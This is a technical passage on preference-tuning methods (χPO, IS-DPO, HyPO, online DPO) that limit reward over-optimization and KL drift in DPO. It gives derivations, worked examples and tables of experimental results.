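Huang and colleagues change one function in the DPO loss, because they consider the KL divergence too weak a guard against errors in a learned reward. Let $e(y)$ be the error in the implicit reward of a response and $z(y)$ the ratio $\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}|e(y)| = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[z\,|e|\big] \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[z]}\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}[e^2]}$$

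The last factor is the error on responses that the reference policy writes, which training on such responses makes small. The other factor depends on the average ratio under the tuned model, which equals 1 plus twice the chi-squared divergence:

$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[(z-1)^2\big]$$

The chi-squared divergence therefore limits how much the errors can grow when the policy changes. The KL divergence averages $\log z$, so it can be small even when some ratios are large. The policy in the previous section was only 0.1 nats from its reference but had an average ratio of about 600, so the bound on the reward error is about 24 times as high on its samples as on reference samples.

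Their objective subtracts beta times the chi-squared divergence and beta times the KL divergence from the reward. At the optimum, the reward of each response equals beta times the slope of the penalty at that response's ratio, up to a constant:

$$r(y) = \beta\,\phi(z) + \text{constant}, \qquad \phi(z) = z + \log z$$

With the KL penalty alone, $\phi(z)$ would be $\log z$, which is the log-ratio in DPO. Their method, $\chi$PO, puts the new function in its place:

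$$\mathcal{L}_{\chi\text{PO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,\phi(z_w)-\beta\,\phi(z_l)\big)\Big]$$

The KL term stays in the objective because a chi-squared penalty alone can give some responses a probability of exactly zero, and the formula linking reward to ratio fails for those responses.

The added $z$ matters only for responses that have become more likely. At a beta of 0.1, DPO can meet the 11-nat target for 75% agreement by raising the preferred response's log-probability by 5.5 nats and lowering the rejected response's by 5.5. With the same drop for the rejected response, $\chi$PO needs to raise the preferred response's log-probability by only 1.4 nats, because the probability ratio is then 4.1, and 4.1 plus its logarithm is 5.5. When both responses have lost probability, as in likelihood displacement, $z$ is close to zero for both and the $\chi$PO loss is almost the same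 as DPO's.

For rewards between 0 and $R$, the largest ratio in the optimal policy grows like $1 + R/\beta$, rather than $e^{R/\beta}$ as under a KL penalty. With $R = 1$ and $\beta = 0.05$, that is roughly 21 compared with 485 million.

In an example from the paper, the reference policy writes a safe response half the time, each of two rare responses once in 2,000 tries, and a poor response the rest of the time. The true rewards are 0.5 for the safe response, 1 for one rare response, and 0 for the other rare response and the poor one. A dataset of 1,000 pairs has a 13.5% chance of containing neither rare response. It then gives no evidence about which one is good, and the learned reward may swap their values. With the swapped reward and a beta of 0.05, DPO's optimal policy writes the bad rare response 96% of the time. $\chi$PO's writes it 0.5% of the time and the safe response 99.4% of the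 time. Raising beta helps DPO only up to about 0.15, where its optimal policy writes the safe response 94% of the time.

The formal guarantee compares the trained model with any other policy $\pi'$. With $n$ pairs sampled from the reference policy, $\chi$PO's reward falls short of that policy's by at most an amount proportional to

$$e^{2R}\sqrt{\frac{C}{n}}, \qquad C = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi'}\left[\frac{\pi'(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right]$$

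if one chooses beta to suit $\pi'$. Comparable bounds for DPO depend on the worst $C$ among all policies the network can express, so they are useless unless the data cover everything.

This result is of limited use for text. By Jensen's inequality, $C$ is at least the exponential of the KL divergence of $\pi'$ from the reference, so with 100,000 pairs the bound is vacuous for any $\pi'$ more than 11.5 nats away. Useful summarization models are often further than that.

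The guarantee also assumes that implicit rewards are bounded for every possible response, including those outside the data, but the loss does not enforce this. In the earlier example where annotators compared only A and B, the $\chi$PO loss at beta 1 also reaches its minimum at a policy that writes C 91% of the time. The assumption rules out that policy because C's implicit reward would be about 900,000, but the loss does not, because no training pair contains C. Huang and colleagues clip the scaled difference in the loss to a fixed range, but this affects only pairs in the dataset. The gradient is zero outside that range, so training no longer corrects the model on a pair whose rejected response has become far too likely.

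The experiment used the same learning rate and other shared settings for both methods, with GPT-4o as judge and three seeds per setting:

| Beta | Epochs | $\chi$PO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

At the same beta, the $\chi$PO models also stayed much closer to the reference in KL divergence. But the two methods' best win rates, 56.5% and 55.8%, differ by less than their standard errors of 1.3 and 2.1 points. DPO's win rate also peaked at around half an epoch in the runs tracked over time, so stopping there might have done as well. The new loss makes a bad choice of beta or run length much less harmful, but there is no evidence here that it raises the best win rate.

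### Weighting the dataset's responses

DPO's squared penalty on margins would have the KL gradient if the pairs came from the current model. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* corrects for the difference with importance weights. The method, IS-DPO, multiplies each pair's loss by

$$w = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)}\cdot\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)} = e^{\,\ell(y_w)+\ell(y_l)}$$

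Pairs keep their influence only while the current model is likely to generate them. The weights require almost no extra computation because DPO already computes the log-probabilities.

If the data come from the reference policy, and that policy gives some probability to every response the tuned model can produce, the weighted penalty has the same average gradient as the KL divergence, up to the factor of 2 described earlier. The paper illustrates this with an example of four responses. As beta fell from 1 to 0.05, the gradient of the ordinary penalty became less aligned with the KL gradient and could point the opposite way, while the gradient of the weighted penalty stayed aligned. Because the example has only four responses, all covered by the reference policy, it mostly confirms the algebra.

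Long responses are harder because $w$ multiplies hundreds of token ratios, and a few pairs with very large weights could dominate a batch. IS-DPO therefore caps $w$. The printed formula takes the maximum of $w$ and the cap, which would set a floor, but the text describes a cap. A cap of $e$, about 2.7, gave the best win rate.

An implementation also has to get two other things right:

- The denominator must be the probability under whichever model wrote the response. With responses from outside models, as in the Olmo 3 data, dividing by the reference policy's probability gives the wrong weights.
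- The weight must count as a constant during differentiation. Otherwise training could lower the loss by making both responses in a pair less likely, which shrinks the weight and moves probability out of the dataset.

The weights become less useful as the model drifts from the reference model. They start at 1, but if the two log-ratios fall to −10 and −20, the weight is about $10^{-13}$ and the pair has almost no effect. In the experiments, the average probability ratio fell throughout training, so the model learned from fewer pairs over time. This is why the paper compares the method to early stopping.

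The method can stop a drift into unseen responses but cannot reverse it. In the example with responses A, B and C, the A–B pair gets a weight of about 0.008 when the policy writes C 90% of the time, so training on that pair nearly stops and C stays at 90%.

The main experiment trained Llama-3.2-3B to summarize Reddit posts, with a larger reward model supplying both the labels and the final judgments. At a beta of 0.01, the performance of the other methods except $\chi$PO peaked after 30% to 40% of the data and then declined. IS-DPO's performance did not decline, and its divergence settled near the 30 nats mentioned earlier. (The printed formula for the KL estimate inverts a ratio and would give about $10^{13}$ at that distance, so the plotted values must come from a different calculation.) At a beta of 0.1, IS-DPO moved further from the reference than the other methods and had a higher win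 rate. The outcome therefore depended less on beta with IS-DPO.

The paper also tested the methods on dialogue (HH-RLHF) and general instructions at a beta of 0.05 for one epoch:

| Method | HH-RLHF win rate, GPT-4 judge | AlpacaEval 2 win rate | MT-Bench score (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 71.1% | 5.81% | 5.39 |
| $\chi$PO | 67.2% | 6.85% | 5.09 |
| IS-DPO | 74.0% | 6.33% | 5.44 |

IS-DPO's lead over DPO is consistent but small, at about three points on HH-RLHF. The results for $\chi$PO, tested here by a team other than the one that proposed it, are mixed. It was the only other method to avoid the decline at low beta, but at this ordinary setting it did worse than DPO on two of the three benchmarks.

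### A KL penalty on the model's own responses

Adding the missing KL term to the DPO loss is the most direct remedy. Song and colleagues call their version hybrid preference optimization (HyPO), because it learns preferences from the fixed dataset and restrains the model using fresh samples. Each training step goes as follows:

1. Draw a batch of preference pairs from the dataset.
2. Compute the DPO log-likelihood on those pairs, $L_{\text{pref}} = \sum\log\sigma(\beta\Delta)$. This is the usual loss without the minus sign, because the algorithm maximizes it.
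3. Draw prompts from the dataset and sample responses to them from the current model. Nobody labels these responses.
4. Compute $L_{\text{KL}} = \sum \log\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\cdot\mathrm{sg}[\ell(y)]$ on the sampled responses. The stop-gradient operator, sg, makes the software treat the log-ratio as a constant.
5. Move the parameters a small step in the direction that increases $L_{\text{pref}} - \kappa L_{\text{KL}}$.

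The new coefficient kappa, which Song and colleagues write as lambda, sets the strength of the penalty. Differentiating $L_{\text{KL}}$ gives $\ell(y)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y)$ for each response, which averages to the KL gradient.

To reduce noise, HyPO samples two responses to each prompt and subtracts each one's log-ratio from the other's. This has the same gradient as $\frac{1}{4}(\ell(y_1)-\ell(y_2))^2$. HyPO's penalty is therefore a squared-margin penalty like the one in DPO, but on pairs sampled from the current model.

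Its weight is surprisingly small. Near the reference policy, DPO at a beta of 0.05 penalizes squared margins on the dataset with a weight of $\beta^2/8$, about 0.0003. In the summarization experiments kappa was 0.0001, which puts a weight of 0.000025 on the fresh pairs, or one twelfth as much. If the offline penalty restrained the KL divergence as the derivation of DPO implies, the extra term would be like raising beta from 0.05 to 0.054. The measured effect was far larger:

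| Model | Method | KL (nats per response) | Win rate against human summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | DPO | 44.9 | 42.2% |
| Pythia 1.4B | HyPO | 27.1 | 46.4% |
| Pythia 2.8B | DPO | 69.0 | 44.4% |
| Pythia 2.8B | HyPO | 49.0 | 50.5% |

The divergence fell by 40% for the smaller model and 29% for the larger one, which suggests the offline penalty had little effect. The comparison of weights is rough, though, because a model 45 nats away is well outside the range where the squared approximation holds.

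Each figure is an average over three seeds, and GPT-4 judged 600 summaries per model. The drop in divergence is many times its standard error. The gain in win rate is less certain for the smaller model, at about two standard errors, and clearer for the larger one. Song and colleagues concede that HyPO's win rates are still below published results for PPO on this task.

Both methods ran at one beta and for one epoch. DPO models can get worse beyond a certain divergence, so plain DPO might also have reached 46% if training had stopped at 27 nats. Song and colleagues also trained the larger model for five epochs and plotted the KL divergence on 300 held-out posts. HyPO limited the divergence better than DPO, but the plot doesn't include win rates, so it is unclear whether the extra epochs were worth running.

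They also fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback, updating only its last four layers:

| Model | MT-Bench average | AlpacaEval 2 win rate, adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 8.10 | 26.0% |
| DPO | 7.75 | 28.4% |
| HyPO | 8.09 | 30.7% |

HyPO avoided the drop on MT-Bench and gained more on AlpacaEval. In this run, however, the penalty also included 0.02 per token of a sampled response, and Song and colleagues report no KL divergence, so the improvement could come from shorter answers, a lower divergence, or both.

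The main drawback is the time spent generating responses. The summarization runs took four to five hours instead of one to two, and the chat run took 18 hours instead of 3. HyPO needs no reward model, which makes it simpler than PPO.

In theory, HyPO is as safe as RLHF only in a constrained form, which maximizes the DPO likelihood over policies whose KL divergence stays within the RLHF bound given earlier. That bound depends on the largest possible reward, which is unknown in practice, so the algorithm uses a fixed kappa. Like lambda in RLHF, a fixed kappa penalizes each nat of divergence but does not limit the total. But the samples provide a running estimate of the divergence. With 128 responses per step and log-ratios with a standard deviation of 20 nats, each estimate has a standard error of about 2 nats. A script could raise kappa whenever a running average exceeds the limit, much as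 the PPO runs in the original DPO paper used a target KL.

Penalizing the forward KL would take less computation, because it needs only responses from the reference policy, which a team can generate once. But the forward KL rises only slightly when the trained policy shifts toward responses that are rare under the reference policy. Moving 10% of the probability to response C in the earlier example raises the reverse KL from 0.11 to 1.16 nats but the forward KL only from 0.12 to 0.23. One way to penalize the forward KL is to add an ordinary fine-tuning loss to DPO. Huang and colleagues prove that this can fail under poor coverage, and its performance also declined at a beta of 0.01 in the IS-DPO experiments.

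### Mistakes in differentiating a sampled KL

The penalty in HyPO depends on getting the gradient right, and Tang and Munos found incorrect versions in several open-source projects and papers. One mistake, described earlier, is to differentiate an estimate of the KL divergence while the sampled responses stay fixed. For the three estimators compared by Schulman, one can work out what this gives on average over whole responses from the current model:

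| Estimator | Value for one sample | Average gradient with the sample fixed |
|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ | $\ell$ | zero |
| $k_2$ | $\frac{1}{2}\ell^2$ | gradient of the reverse KL |
| $k_3$ | $e^{-\ell}-1+\ell$ | gradient of the forward KL |

The result for $k_3$ follows because $e^{-\ell}$ is the ratio of the reference policy's probability to the tuned model's. Multiplying by this ratio turns an average over the tuned model's responses into one over the reference policy's, and $-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y)]$ is the gradient of the forward KL. Therefore $k_2$ is the only one of the three estimators that is safe to differentiate as a reverse KL penalty, even though it measures large divergences worst.

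Leaving out the stop-gradient in step 4 of HyPO causes a different error. The gradient for each response becomes $(\ell(y) + \log\pi_\theta(y))\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y)$, which on average minimizes the KL divergence minus the model's entropy. The minimum is a flattened version of the reference policy, with probabilities proportional to the square roots of the original ones. If the reference policy gives two responses probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the faulty penalty pulls the model toward 0.75 and 0.25.

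Tang and Munos's other warning concerns the order of tokens. By the chain rule, the KL divergence is the expected sum of the next-token divergences $D_t$, so it seems natural to sample a response, compute each $D_t$ exactly and differentiate the sum. This gives only part of the gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathrm{KL} = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_t \nabla_\theta D_t \;+\; \sum_t \Big(\sum_{s>t} D_s\Big)\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big]$$

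The faulty version omits the second sum, which accounts for how each token affects the divergence of the text that follows. Suppose the tuned model and the reference policy both start with "a" or "b" half the time, but after "a" their next-token distributions differ by 2 nats and after "b" they agree. The full gradient pushes the model to start with "a" less often. The partial gradient doesn't change the first token's probabilities, because the two models agree there. It still pulls the text after "a" toward the reference, so the penalty has some effect but is weaker than intended. Summing $k_2$ over single tokens has the same flaw, so the log-ratio has to be summed over the whole response before squaring.

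### Replacing the pairs with the model's own responses

Training on pairs sampled from the current model addresses the coverage problem directly. Online DPO does this with the ordinary DPO loss. As in the online IPO runs described earlier, a labeler picks the better of two fresh responses. DPO's penalty then acts on the responses the model now gives. If response C makes up 10% of the output, 18% of fresh pairs compare it with A or B, versus two in a million when the pairs come from the reference policy. If C is bad, it loses these comparisons and training lowers its probability again.

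The labeler is the weak point because its errors can mislead the policy, as they do in PPO, whether it is a person, a reward model or another language model. A reward model that always picks the higher-scoring response also produces unanimous labels, which have no finite target margin under the DPO loss. Sampling the winner with its Bradley-Terry probability, computed from the two scores, avoids this, as does using the IPO loss.

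Refreshing the data in rounds is cheaper than doing so at every step, but many recipes also replace the reference policy with the latest model at the start of each round. This removes the limit on the total divergence. If each round reaches its optimum for the same reward, the reference gains another factor of $e^{r/\beta}$ every time, and after $k$ rounds the policy is

$$\pi_k(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{k\,r(y)/\beta}$$

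which is the optimum of a single round at $\beta/k$. Five rounds at a beta of 0.1 therefore amount to one round at 0.02. Keeping the original reference policy in the loss avoids this, and so does measuring the divergence from the original model after every round.

The best evidence for fresh pairs is still Tang and colleagues' comparison of online and offline IPO. Most of the online gain disappeared when they shuffled the online pairs and trained offline on them, so occasional refreshes may capture only part of that gain. Xu and colleagues' iterated DPO, which updated the reference model each round, improved on plain DPO in dialogue but left the programming models worse than before training.

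### Comparing the remedies

None of these experiments used a model of more than 11 billion parameters, except for the iterated DPO runs on programming.

| Remedy | Samples from the current model | New labels | Limit on the KL in theory | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping at a measured limit | At checkpoints | None | Yes, apart from overshoot and sampling error | No direct test; DPO win rates often peak within the first epoch |
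| Chi-squared penalty ($\chi$PO) | None | None | Only at the exact optimum, with bounded rewards | Win rate of 48.0% against DPO's 38.0% after four epochs at beta 0.05, with lower KL |
| Importance weights (IS-DPO) | None | None | None; training stalls as weights shrink | About 30 nats and no decline at beta 0.01; more KL than DPO at beta 0.1 |
| KL penalty on samples (HyPO) | Every step | None | Only in the constrained form; a fixed kappa sets a price | KL from 44.9 to 27.1 nats at 1.4B parameters and from 69.0 to 49.0 at 2.8B |
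| Fresh pairs | Every step or every round | Yes | Only with bounded rewards, the original reference policy and full convergence | Higher win rates at equal KL on four datasets, using the IPO loss |
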